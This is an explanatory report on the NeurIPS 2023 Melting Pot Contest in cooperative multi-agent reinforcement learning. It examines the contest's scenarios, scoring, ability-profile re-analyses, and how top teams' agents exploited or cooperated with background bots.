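# The Melting Pot Contest at NeurIPS 2023: how well its agents cooperated with unfamiliar co-players

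## The contest and how it measured cooperation with strangers

The Melting Pot Contest was a machine-learning competition at NeurIPS 2023, one of the field's main annual conferences. Researchers from MIT, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation (a British charity that funds research on cooperation in AI) ran it on the competition platform AIcrowd. Between 31 August and 18 November 2023, teams built groups of software agents for four simulated worlds. The organisers then placed those agents among unfamiliar bots and ranked the teams by the reward their agents collected. The contest drew more than 600 participants in over 100 teams and had a prize fund of $10,000.

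*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report on the event, defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many kinds of other agents. Earlier contests had tested single aspects of cooperation, such as negotiation or teamwork with new partners. The organisers wanted a broader comparison that favoured skills that help cooperation more than they help other ends. General social skill was not enough for them, because an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats.

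The contest was in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world, each guided by rewards. It used mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a shared fishery, for example, all the boats benefit if the stock survives, but each can gain by taking somewhat more than its share.

### From substrate to scenario

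Agents that train together adapt to one another's habits, and what they learn can become useless when their partners change. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built the Melting Pot suite to test for this weakness. Testers can create a new multi-agent test by changing the co-players in an existing game, whereas a new test world for a single agent takes about as much work as a new computer game. Leibo and colleagues call the physical world, with its map, objects and rules, the substrate. The agents under test form the focal population, and the pre-trained bots that join them form the background population. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular background population and a fixed number of players from each population. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, enlarged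 the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

Focal agents may practise in the substrate without limit, but under the original protocol they never train with the background bots. Leibo and colleagues compare this to building self-driving cars without knowing whether they will be a few among many human drivers or most of the traffic. Scenarios therefore come in two modes. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar visitors are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and must fit in with the others' established habits. The evaluator draws each focal player independently from the submitted population, so a team cannot assign fixed roles in advance. A population could consist of a single policy (a rule for choosing actions from what the agent has observed), in which case all the focal players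 were copies of it.

### The four games

All four substrates are two-dimensional grid worlds. An agent sees an 11-by-11 window of squares, mostly in front of it. Agents cannot send messages, so they can signal only through visible actions.

In **Clean Up**, seven players earn one point for each apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard beside a river that steadily fills with pollution. They grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and eventually stop growing. Cleaning the river benefits everyone, but a player has to leave the orchard to do it and can't eat apples in the meantime. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps. The bots in the public scenarios include altruists that keep cleaning whatever the others do, free riders that never clean, and bots that alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating. Other bots, called reciprocators, clean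 only while at least two other players are cleaning, or at least three in the "suspicious" version.

**Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena** has eight players, who collect green tokens to cooperate and red tokens to defect. When one player fires an interaction beam at another, both score points based on the tokens they hold. Two pure cooperators get 3 points each, and two pure defectors get 1 each. If a pure defector meets a pure cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A mixed collection counts as a mixed strategy, so holding four green tokens and one red amounts to cooperating with probability 0.8. Two players with that mixture get 2.76 points each. After any interaction, both players leave the game for 50 steps and return with one token of each colour. The public bots include unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and "grim" reciprocators, which cooperate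 until someone has defected on them once, twice or three times, depending on the bot, and then defect for the rest of the episode.

In **Territory: Rooms**, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward by painting walls in their own colour. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then gives its owner reward at random times for as long as the claim lasts. The obvious peaceful division is one room each. But two hits from a beam destroy a wall permanently, and two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode, which frees all its walls for others to claim. An invader can gain a lot, though it leaves its own room undefended and may start fighting that reduces everyone's reward. In the public scenarios, the focal agents meet either aggressive bots that often invade their neighbours or inert bots that do nothing. Each kind appears in two scenarios, one with a single bot among eight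 focal agents and one with eight bots and a single focal agent.

**Allelopathic Harvest** puts sixteen players in a field of 348 berry plants, initially split equally among red, green and blue. A berry of a player's favoured colour is worth 2 points and any other berry 1 point. By default, eight players favour red and eight favour green. Each unripe berry ripens with a probability proportional to the number of plants of its colour. When every berry is unripe, the starting mixture yields about 0.2 ripe berries per step across the field, while a field of one colour yields about 0.6. Everyone therefore gains if the whole field is one colour, but the two groups prefer different colours, and each player would rather eat than spend time replanting. Players can also hit each other with a beam, and a player hit twice within 50 steps loses 10 points. In two public scenarios, four focal agents that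 favour red join twelve bots, which tend to plant green in one scenario and red in the other, easier one. In the third, fourteen focal agents join two bots that plant either red or green.

### How the organisers made the bots

The bots were also trained with reinforcement learning, but their designers could reward any event in the substrate directly, so they could decide what behaviour they wanted and choose rewards to produce it. Contestants lacked this advantage because their agents had to learn from pixels and the game's own rewards.

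When no single reward was enough, the designers built what Agapiou and colleagues call a puppet, a neural network that learns several simple behaviours, each tied to a goal. A short hand-written script selects the goal. In Clean Up, for example, the script can activate cleaning whenever enough other players are cleaning. During training, the goals switched at random intervals, and the network earned reward for following the current one. Other bots, such as the aggressors in Territory: Rooms, needed no script. The aggressors trained on the game's ordinary rewards alongside partners that earned extra for firing at others, and they learned to fight while still collecting territory. For Allelopathic Harvest, the designers trained a larger set of bots and kept those that strongly tended to plant a given colour.

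Because the bots would later face unknown agents, the designers also included training partners that were likely to resemble contestants' agents. Trivedi and colleagues finally tested each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, both familiar and unfamiliar, and rejected candidates that did not show the behavior their rewards were designed to produce. These tests are reasonable evidence of how a bot behaves among learned agents, but weaker evidence of how it responds to tactics that no learned agent had tried on it.

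### Three phases, with the public scenarios open to any use

In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents, at up to two entries a day, for scoring on 22 public scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues had published these scenarios as the test set for the four substrates, but the contest let teams practise on them. Teams could see the code and the properties of the bots, and Trivedi and colleagues state that teams could use the scenarios however they wished in designing their solutions. They could train against the bots, or study them and write rules to suit. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* also did not restrict how teams built an agent, provided that it made no outside connections during evaluation. Hand-written behaviour was therefore allowed, and the eventual winner relied on it.

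A ten-day practice generalisation phase followed in November. The organisers had made 51 new scenarios and kept their code and bots hidden. In this phase, 23 teams received scores on 12 of the scenarios, three per substrate, and could still change their agents in response. The contest page on AIcrowd had announced the practice set as new validation scenarios from the same distribution as the final test, but Trivedi and colleagues report that the 12 were among the 51 scenarios used in the final test. If so, teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test, though only as scores.

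For the final evaluation, each of the 23 teams chose up to three of its existing submissions. The organisers ran these on all 51 held-out scenarios and counted each team's best. They normally ran 80 episodes per submission, but *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later re-analysis of the scores, reports 20 for eight weaker submissions.

According to *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the held-out scenarios came from the same distribution as the public ones. They differed in features such as the mode, the numbers of focal and background players, and the mixture of reciprocators and bots that follow a convention. A team that had studied the public bots closely could therefore expect to face similar bots in the final.

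### Focal return and total welfare

Teams competed on focal return, the average reward per focal agent. For a scenario with N players, of whom m are focal, Leibo and colleagues define it as

$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here R<sub>i</sub> is the total reward of player i over an episode, and c<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a bot. The expectation covers the random draw of players from the two populations. Social welfare, as Trivedi and colleagues define it, is the plain sum of everyone's rewards. If n is the number of bots and B the background return, meaning the average reward per bot, then expected welfare is

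$$W = mF + nB$$

The ranking used only F. Welfare falls even as F rises whenever the bots' total loss is greater than the focal agents' total gain. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents, so a modest loss per bot is enough to outweigh that gain.

In a hypothetical Prisoner's Dilemma episode, for example, one focal agent plays once with each of seven bots that always cooperate, and there are no other interactions. If the focal agent cooperates, it earns 7 × 3 = 21 points and each bot earns 3, so welfare is 42. If it defects, it earns 7 × 5 = 35 points and the bots earn nothing, so welfare is 35. Defecting therefore raises focal return by two thirds but lowers welfare by a sixth.

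One of the public scenarios is almost exactly a case that Agapiou and colleagues describe, in which a lone visitor among unconditional cooperators gets the highest reward by always defecting. They add that the visitor would not know under test conditions what kind of partners it faced, but contestants did know this, at least for the public version.

Against the grim reciprocators, by contrast, cooperation scores higher over three or more encounters. These bots never cooperate again once the focal agent has defected. A focal agent that always defects therefore gets 5 points at the first encounter and 1 at each later one, while one that always cooperates gets 3 every time. Their totals are equal after two encounters, and the cooperator leads 9 to 7 after three. With such partners a high focal return does reflect cooperation, so what the contest score measured depends on which bots filled the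 scenarios.

The Cooperative AI Foundation told entrants in *Melting Pot Contest 2023* that agents had to cooperate to get a high return. Trivedi and colleagues stated a weaker condition, that the chosen scenarios were ones in which an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting welfare. This allows scenarios in which an agent can do as well, or better, without promoting welfare. Agapiou and colleagues had decided against ranking agents by total reward because the total is always zero in purely competitive games, so it cannot serve the whole suite. That reason has little force for this contest, since none of its four games is purely competitive. They had also proposed background return as a secondary measure to reveal harm to the other players, but it did not count towards the ranking.

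An agent can therefore fail in two ways. Its score may drop when its partners change, which can show up in its focal return. It may also score well with new partners at their expense, which can show up only in the partners' rewards and the agent's conduct.

### What a score of 1 means

Raw rewards differ greatly in scale between games, so the organisers rescaled each scenario's focal return:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{F - F_{\text{worst}}}{F_{\text{best}} - F_{\text{worst}}}$$

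The worst baseline agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, but other agents can score outside that range. Under the rules published on AIcrowd, the organisers averaged the scores within each substrate and then across all four substrates. Scores have no upper limit, and a narrow gap between the baselines magnifies small differences. If the worst baseline earned 10 points and the best 12, an agent that earned 20 would score 5.

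Trivedi and colleagues describe the range in two ways. In one passage it comes from the best and worst baseline results in *Melting Pot 2.0*, and in another it comes from a random policy and "exploiters", agents trained on the test scenarios.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms: ACB and V-MPO, which are general-purpose, and OPRE, which was designed for multi-agent settings. They also trained "prosocial" variants, whose agents shared their rewards. All these agents trained with one another in the substrate and met the bots only at test time. The researchers added an exploiter for each scenario, which trained there on its own reward, as a rough upper bound, and an agent that acted at random as a rough lower bound. They then assigned 0 to the agent that did worst and 1 to the agent that did best. These were often the random agent and the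 exploiter, but in the Clean Up scenario with three free-riding visitors, the exploiter did no better than random play.

AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, a notice to contestants, explains the remaining conflict. The leaderboard at first scored the exploiter as 1 and random play as 0 in every scenario. The organisers then noticed the discrepancy with *Melting Pot 2.0* and adopted that paper's rule for all phases, including the final. They expected no significant change in the ranking, although changing a scenario's range does alter its weight in the average.

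On each of the 22 public scenarios, a score of 1 equals the return of the best agent that Agapiou and colleagues tested there. In many cases, that agent had trained on the same scenario.

The 51 held-out scenarios did not exist when *Melting Pot 2.0* appeared, so they had no published range. The organisers may have run the old baselines on the new scenarios and trained a fresh exploiter for each, or they may have carried over ranges from similar public scenarios. It is unclear from the two passages in the contest report and from AIcrowd's notice which they did. If they ran the baselines again, a held-out score above 1 would mean that a team's agents had outperformed every baseline on the same test, including any exploiter trained for it. If they carried over ranges, it would mean only that the agents had exceeded a score set with different bots.

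## Scores on the held-out scenarios and what they reflect

### Eight teams above the baseline in each phase

In the final evaluation, 8 of the 23 teams scored above 1, meaning they outperformed the best earlier baseline. Trivedi and colleagues report that 8 teams had also done so in each of the two earlier phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
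|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The counts do not show the sharp drop that would be expected on the hidden scenarios if the leading agents had only learned to handle the public bots, but they are a crude measure. The eight teams that passed the mark may not have been the same each time, and a team could have fallen from 1.8 to 1.1 without changing the count. Fifty teams dropped out after the development phase, and the 23 that stayed could choose their final entries after seeing scores on 12 of the hidden scenarios. A score of 1 may also have been easier or harder to reach on the held-out scenarios, since it is unclear how the organisers set the range there.

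Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the final scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than they had expected. They offered this as a possible reason why teams could win by doing well in only a few games, but it also affects how to interpret the steady counts. Since both sets came from the same distribution, beating the baseline on both is good evidence that a team's agents could handle new combinations of familiar kinds of partner, but much weaker evidence that they could handle new kinds of partner.

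The final scores are more precise than the development scores. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so going from 4 episodes to 80 cuts it by a factor of about 4.5. With only 4 episodes and so many submissions, some of the best development scores were probably due to luck. In the final, the 95% confidence intervals of the top 12 teams overlapped very little, and Trivedi and colleagues treat the differences between teams as significant. The order might still have changed with a different selection of scenarios.

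The organisers also checked whether a few extreme episodes had determined the ranking. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives each team's interquartile mean, which is the average after dropping the best and worst quarters of the episodes. By this measure the teams kept their order but were much closer together, so extreme episodes explain a good part of the winning margins but not the ranking.

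### High averages with failures in some games

Trivedi and colleagues found that the top two teams excelled in some of the four games and did very badly in others. Teams with such uneven results could still rank at the top because the scoring rule published by AIcrowd averaged the four game scores without capping them.

Suppose a team scores 2.4 and 1.6 in two games and 0.3 and 0.2 in the other two. Its average is 4.5 / 4 = 1.125, which beats the best baseline, even though its agents score closer to the worst baseline than to the best in half the games. It also ranks above a team that scores 1.1 in every game. If the organisers had dropped the highest and lowest of its four game scores, its average would have been 0.95. Their interquartile check trimmed episodes rather than game scores, so it did not directly test for this weakness in the average.

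In hindsight, Trivedi and colleagues thought that ranking teams by their scores in each substrate would have stopped anyone from winning this way, but they did not propose an exact rule. One could rank the teams within each substrate and average the ranks, so that a huge win in one substrate counts no more than a narrow one.

They suggest that the top two teams had probably overfitted their training to certain substrates. Overfitting usually means doing well on the data used in development and worse on new data. Showing this would require comparing each team's public and held-out scores game by game. Poor scores on both sets in the same game would point to a weak agent rather than a failure to generalise.

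The uneven results may have other causes. Each team submitted a separate population for each game, so doing well in one did not require doing worse in another. A team may have spent more time on some games, or used a method that suited some better than others. Simple mistakes also mattered. Team rookie, one of the six leading teams whose methods the appendix describes, mixed up the codes for red and blue in Allelopathic Harvest, found the error only on the last day of the competition, and reported poor results in that game.

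### The organisers' profiles of eight submissions

To see what different agents were good at, Trivedi and colleagues analysed eight submissions with a measurement layout, a Bayesian model that infers a system's abilities from its scores and the demands of each task. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, where they define a layout as a network that links the features of a task to a system's abilities to predict its performance. Once researchers have estimated those abilities from past results, they can use the layout to predict results on new tasks.

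The contest version had eight abilities, one for each of the four games and four for playing as a resident, playing as a visitor, defence and flexibility. For each ability, the model subtracts the scenario's demand from the agent's level and converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies these numbers, along with a noise term, to predict the score.

The winning team had the lowest estimate for Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did well as a visitor and in defence and flexibility. Team 11, which was weak in most respects, had the highest estimate for Allelopathic Harvest. All eight submissions had low estimates in both games. The Clean Up estimates varied more, from 1.28 to 2.22 on the model's scale.

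The organisers tested the model by fitting it to 90% of the scenarios and predicting scores on the rest, and repeated this three times. On average, its squared error was about half that of predicting each submission's mean score. The improvement was largest for Team 11, whose error fell from 0.120 to 0.012, and there was no improvement for Team 6. These figures are rough because each test used only about five scenarios per submission. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that gives no ability profile, predicted the scores more accurately than the model did.

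The profiles confirm that the overall ranking hides large differences between games. They are less informative about cooperation, because an "ability" in Prisoner's Dilemma essentially summarizes how much reward an agent collected there.

### A later model of prosocial abilities

In September 2025, Tešić and colleagues published a re-analysis that tried to measure cooperation more directly. All five authors had also co-written the contest report, so the re-analysis is not independent. They replaced the four game abilities with the organisers' annotations of the 51 held-out scenarios, which consist of 16 yes-or-no tags for demands such as reciprocity, forgiveness and teaching.

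Tešić and colleagues kept only one tag from each group that applied to exactly the same scenarios. One group was partner choice, time pressure and ostracism, and the other was teaching and sanctioning. They then removed every tag that did not correlate negatively with the score, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven tags remained: prosocial behaviour towards newcomers, visiting, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

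They fitted a separate model to each of 26 entries, using average scores over blocks of five episodes. They first rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. In the model, δ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if demand j is present in block i and 0 if it is absent. The entry has an ability θ<sub>j</sub> for each demand and a single "base chance" ρ, which applies whenever a demand is absent:

$$\lambda_{ij} = (1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

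The expected score Λ<sub>i</sub> is the product of these values over all seven demands:

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_{ij}$$

The observed score then varies around this expectation:

$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}\big(\Lambda_i\nu,\;(1-\Lambda_i)\nu\big)$$

Higher values of the parameter ν give less spread. The prior for each ability is uniform between 0 and 1, but the prior for the base chance gives more weight to high values.

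The formula multiplies the seven values, which makes the substantial assumption that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which applies measurement layouts to AI agents, describes the method of combining several demands as the central modelling choice.

Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.9 and an ability of 0.4 for reciprocity. Its expected score is 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.48, when no demand is present, and 0.4 × 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.21, when reciprocity is the only demand. The name "base chance" is therefore misleading. In the formula, the probability of success with no demands present is the base chance raised to the seventh power, although Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance itself as that probability.

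Higher-scoring entries generally had a higher base chance, estimated at about 0.82 to 0.85 for Teams 1 to 3 and about 0.74 for Team 11. However, some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following than some of the leaders. Tešić and colleagues concluded that the leading submissions may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability, and so exploited a weakness in the contest.

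### What the ability estimates mean

An ability estimate means little without the same entry's base chance, because a demand lowers the expected score if the ability is below the base chance and raises it if the ability is above. The table applies the formula to the published estimates for three entries, assuming all three share the same rescaled range.

| Entry | Base chance | Reciprocity | Expected score, no demand | Expected score, reciprocity only |
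|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 (the winner's best) | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Team 4, entry 17 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Team 10, entry 23 | 0.760 | 0.651 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Team 4's entry clearly does better than the winner's when reciprocity is the only demand. Team 10's entry also has a higher reciprocity estimate than the winner's, but its expected score is slightly lower. Its score falls less when reciprocity is required because it starts lower. Some comparisons of "ability" between entries therefore don't show which would score higher with the bots in question.

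The link between base chance and total score is also less surprising than it looks, because every absent demand contributes a factor of ρ. Several of the demands are rare, so the base chance affects the prediction in almost every scenario, and any agent that scores well in general will have a high base chance. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that general competence could explain the pattern, and the estimates do not separate competence from deliberate exploitation of the contest.

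The organisers' choice of demands makes the exploitation interpretation even harder to support. They calculated correlations from the stronger entries, those with 80 episodes per scenario, and kept only the tags associated with lower scores. As a group, these entries were therefore bound to score worse when any of the seven remaining demands was present. If the leading entries had handled a cooperative demand well, its tag could have been dropped for that reason. This step removed the tags for defence and flexibility, two of the winner's strengths in the organisers' profiles. A scenario with none of the seven demands may therefore still have required another kind of cooperation.

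Differences between the games could also explain some of the ability estimates. Tešić and colleagues did not include the substrate in their model because they had too little data. If many of the scenarios tagged for reciprocity were in Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner's low reciprocity estimate could largely reflect its poor results in that game. The duplicate tags create a similar problem, since an estimate labelled "teaching" could equally be an estimate of sanctioning.

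The estimates also differ in precision. For reciprocity, the model's 94% interval is 0.38 to 0.45 for the winner's best entry and 0.76 to 0.91 for Team 4's entry 17, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. The winner's interval for forgiveness is wider, from 0.65 to 0.97. Tešić and colleagues found no significant differences between entries in forgiveness, teaching or time pressure, possibly because few scenarios tested them.

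### Which entries and scenarios the findings cover

Before fitting their model, Tešić and colleagues ran a regression that gives a mean normalised score of 1.199 across the 26 entries, although 15 of the 23 teams in the contest finished below 1. The mean is higher than those results suggest because the entries came from only 12 teams, which appear to be the top 12. The teams are numbered 1 to 12 and had up to three entries each. Teams 1 to 8 supplied 18 entries, the same number that the organisers ran for 80 episodes, and Teams 9 to 12 supplied the other eight. If the first group averaged 1.35 and the second 0.86, for example, the overall mean would be about 1.2. The regression also weights every scenario equally, whereas the contest weighted every game equally, so the two averages need not agree exactly.

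A "lower-scoring" entry in the re-analysis is therefore one from the weaker part of the top 12 teams, and the results do not cover the other 11 teams. The 26 entries are also not independent. Team 1's three entries have reciprocity estimates of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.42, which suggests that they behaved similarly with reciprocating partners.

For the ability profiles, Tešić and colleagues used only agents for which the model had an R² above 0.25, meaning it explained more than a quarter of the variation in the test scores. This was a sensible way to avoid interpreting models that did not work, but it excluded the agents whose results had least to do with the seven demands. Even for the agents that remained, up to three quarters of the variation could be unexplained.

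The test of predictive accuracy was also easier than it may appear, because at least some of the new episodes the model predicted came from scenarios that were also in its training set. An entry with 80 episodes had 16 blocks in each of 51 scenarios, and 653 of these 816 blocks went into the training set. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, the researchers cannot have kept every scenario entirely in one set. The organisers' earlier test was smaller, but it used one average per scenario, so it did predict results in scenarios outside the training set.

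Both sets of profiles are based only on focal return. An agent that got a high return by exploiting reciprocating bots would therefore receive a high estimate for reciprocity, even if it never reciprocated.

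## What the submitted agents did to their co-players

A team could raise its focal return either by cooperating with the organisers' bots or by taking reward from them. To see which had happened, Trivedi and colleagues compared focal and background returns for the top 12 submissions and watched videos of the agents. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns. The problem was most severe among hard-coded entries, which followed explicit rules written by a person.

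The size of the harm is uncertain. Trivedi and colleagues published the returns for each game only as charts, reported no statistical test of the pattern, and did not say what the bots would have earned with other partners.

The background return can also be low when the focal agents behave well. In the public Clean Up scenario with four altruistic bots, the bots spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the three focal agents maximise total welfare there by eating and never cleaning, so the bots earn little even then. The submitted agents' rules and recorded behaviour are better evidence of how they treated their co-players than the background return is.

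### The hard-coded entries

Team Marlshmallows won the contest with hand-written rules for each game. Trivedi and colleagues report that the highest-scoring entry was hard-coded. It could distinguish focal agents from bots, avoided other players' beams and used breadth-first search to find the shortest paths. Of the five leading entries they describe in detail, only Marlshmallows' matches this description. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024) report in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* that their team, rookie, came second.

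Marlshmallows improved its rules by watching the agents play and fixing the weaknesses it saw. Trivedi and colleagues think that this worked well because the games were easy to understand, and that learned agents might have had the advantage in more complicated ones.

In Territory: Rooms, each Marlshmallows agent starts with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from its claiming beam, which paints walls from a distance. It treats any neighbour that does not do the same as a bot. Agents can typically see only four of the other eight players at the start, so the team added a second signal. When two agents first see each other, both must fire the claiming beam. A Marlshmallows agent has at most eight such meetings, so the agents classify any player that fires the beam more than eight times as a bot.

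The agents then paint the nearest walls that are unclaimed or belong to a bot, and from step 70 they break through walls to reach more of them. When they can reach a bot, they try to get it within range of the beam that removes players. They track when the bot last fired so they can attack before it can fire again, and they retreat when they are injured or have just fired. Under these rules, teammates divide the territory without fighting each other and attack only the bots.

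The team's Clean Up rules also start with recognition but treat outsiders better. The agents line up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners while the others only eat. One cleaner leaves to eat after seeing at least two other players in the water within the past 20 steps, and the other after seeing three. Both also leave after 20 steps without seeing dirt, and they return to cleaning when they see no apples. According to Agapiou and colleagues, apples grow fastest when two players clean at once. Marlshmallows therefore provided enough cleaners when nobody else would clean, which also benefited free-riding bots. When enough bots were cleaning, its agents left the work to them.

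In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents plant red berries and fire at any green player that comes within range. A player's colour shows which berry it last planted, so the agents punish players for planting green, regardless of who they are. Punishment can support cooperation, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the event, *Cooperative AI Contest*, lists sanctioning defectors as an example of cooperative behaviour. However, Agapiou and colleagues write that the four visitors have to accept green as the convention in the public scenario where twelve bots plant green. Agents that fire at green players in that scenario are attacking the majority for following its own convention.

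Team monkey_king also wrote its rules by hand, but its agents were less aggressive at first. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, they spend the first 35 steps of Territory: Rooms painting their own walls, without using the claiming beam to paint the neighbour's side. Until step 100 they watch from the centre of the room, repaint any walls a neighbour takes, and remove intruders. They then begin to claim unoccupied walls next door, and after step 200 they invade a neighbouring room if most of its walls are unclaimed. In Clean Up they line up, count their team members and assign roles. With three or more team members present, one always cleans, whatever the bots do.

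### Two episodes on video

Trivedi and colleagues published stills from two episodes to illustrate coordination within a team. In Territory: Rooms, two focal agents eliminate the only bot and then share the territory, which the researchers describe as anti-social.

Eliminating a bot harms it severely but may barely change total welfare. Each painted wall gives its owner about 0.01 points per step, so a bot that holds ten walls with 900 steps left would earn about 90 more points. If the two focal agents eliminate it and quickly claim all ten walls, they gain nearly all of those points. The group loses only the reward missed while the walls are repainted, plus about 9 points for each wall the attackers destroy.

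The other episode is from Clean Up, with bots that start cleaning when a focal agent does. The focal agents line up to recognise one another, prompt the bots to clean, and then spend all their time eating apples. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily anti-social. The bots do the work, but everyone benefits from the cleaner river. Agapiou and colleagues had described a similar opportunity in a public scenario with five suspicious reciprocators, where visitors can "safely free-ride after inducing the background population to cooperate once".

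Trivedi and colleagues write that the agents learned this coordination. However, Marlshmallows and monkey_king, the two leading entries whose agents line up in Clean Up, were both hand-written, so people probably designed it. The stills show that it occurred, but there is no count of how often.

The scoring favored both tactics because it counted only the focal agents' rewards, and all the focal agents in an episode came from one team. Teams therefore gained by taking what they could from the bots and avoiding fights among their own agents, since reward taken from a team member left the team's score unchanged. Agents could not send messages, but a fixed opening sequence of actions could serve as a password that only team members knew.

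### Learned agents and their rewards

Team rookie combined learning with hand-set strategies. Qin and colleagues trained one neural network to identify what was in each grid square and another to estimate the value of each action. They used value decomposition, which represents the value of the team's joint action as a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i$$

Here Q<sub>i</sub> is the value that agent i assigns to its own action, given what it has observed. Training adjusts these values together so that their sum predicts the team's total future reward. The method therefore encourages agents to help their team, but that total does not include the bots' rewards.

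Qin and colleagues added simple computer-controlled players to the training games to prepare the agents for outsiders. They used two alongside six learning agents in Allelopathic Harvest, one alongside four in Clean Up and one alongside seven in Prisoner's Dilemma. In Territory: Rooms, a single agent trained alone. The team thought agents in that game should be extremely aggressive, so it gave them a recognition routine too. The agents first paint only the middle of the walls on each side, look for others doing the same, and then try to take other players' territory.

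Team Tess-v1 relied on reward shaping, which adds rewards to encourage chosen behaviours. In Clean Up, whenever any player ate an apple, the agents that had cleaned during the past ten steps also received a reward. This taught them to clean where it would help apples grow, whoever ate them. In Territory: Rooms, the team gave 0.75 points for capturing a wall and 1 point for eliminating a player. The same learning method could therefore produce helpful or harmful behaviour, depending on what the team rewarded.

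In Allelopathic Harvest, the Tess-v1 team at first gave its agents 1 point for eating a berry, planting red or eliminating a player that planted another colour. The agents came to value attacking too much, so the team cut that reward to 0.5 and raised the reward for eating to 1.25. When the agents trained only with one another, they soon planted only red and forgot the value of attacking players that planted other colours. The team then trained four learning agents alongside twelve that acted at random.

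MeltingTeam used actor-critic learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. To make training more stable and help the agents generalise, the team had them share rewards and adopt "personas". Each agent chose a persona at random at the start of an episode. When the population's average reward rose, agents with a prosocial persona gained reward and those with an anti-social persona lost it. In Clean Up, each agent received the average reward of all the agents, plus a bonus, smaller than the reward for an apple, for removing pollution.

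MeltingTeam also tried two more direct ways to prepare its agents for unfamiliar partners. Training them with the organisers' public bots gave little benefit and, because of implementation difficulties, slowed training. Using a different scenario in each episode made training unstable because the scenarios had such different ranges of reward, and rescaling the rewards did not fix this. The team dropped both methods from its final entry. It was working to a deadline and gave no figures for either attempt, so its experience is only weak evidence against training with varied partners.

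### Cooperating with one's own side in Prisoner's Dilemma

Team rookie and MeltingTeam both thought the best strategy in Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against bots, although rookie also considered weaker cooperation with bots. The contest's scoring explains why. When two focal agents meet, both payoffs count towards the team's score, so mutual cooperation adds 6 points, defection by one of them adds 5, and mutual defection adds 2. When a focal agent meets a bot, only the agent's own payoff counts, so defecting gains it 2 extra points if the bot cooperates and 1 if the bot defects.

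Repeated meetings with the grim reciprocators can change this. Over n meetings with a bot that retaliates after k defections, where n is at least k, an agent that always defects earns 5k + (n − k) points, while one that always cooperates earns 3n. Cooperation earns more only if n is greater than 2k, so if the bot retaliates after three defections, it takes at least seven meetings. This may be why rookie thought such bots encouraged defection.

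MeltingTeam could not carry out its preferred strategy because its agents had trouble telling focal agents from bots in the images they received. The leading teams with described strategies submitted the following:

| Team | Method | Behaviour or training in Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules | Preferred red tokens and approached the nearest available player, focal or not |
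| rookie | Value decomposition with hand-set strategies | Each agent started as a pure cooperator or a pure defector; defectors could not initiate an interaction |
| Tess-v1 | Shaped rewards | Rewarded for collecting green tokens and for cooperative interactions |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Cooperated until other players had defected on it five times, then defected |
| MeltingTeam | Actor-critic learning | Trained with 3 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for any other outcome |

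None of these entries fully distinguished its own side from outsiders. Rookie's rule only prevented two defectors from starting an interaction with each other.

The winning team's agents often defected on one another. If two of them each add two red tokens to the starting pair of one red and one green, they each earn about 1.7 points when they meet, compared with 3 for two pure cooperators. This may help explain the winner's poor results in this game. By contrast, monkey_king's hand-written rule reciprocated, much as the organisers' grim bots did, but it tolerated more defection before retaliating.

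MeltingTeam found that always cooperating generally gave a higher focal return than always defecting. Unconditional cooperation can therefore be worthwhile in scenarios where most of an agent's partners come from its own team, even if some bots exploit it.

### An earlier result on shared rewards

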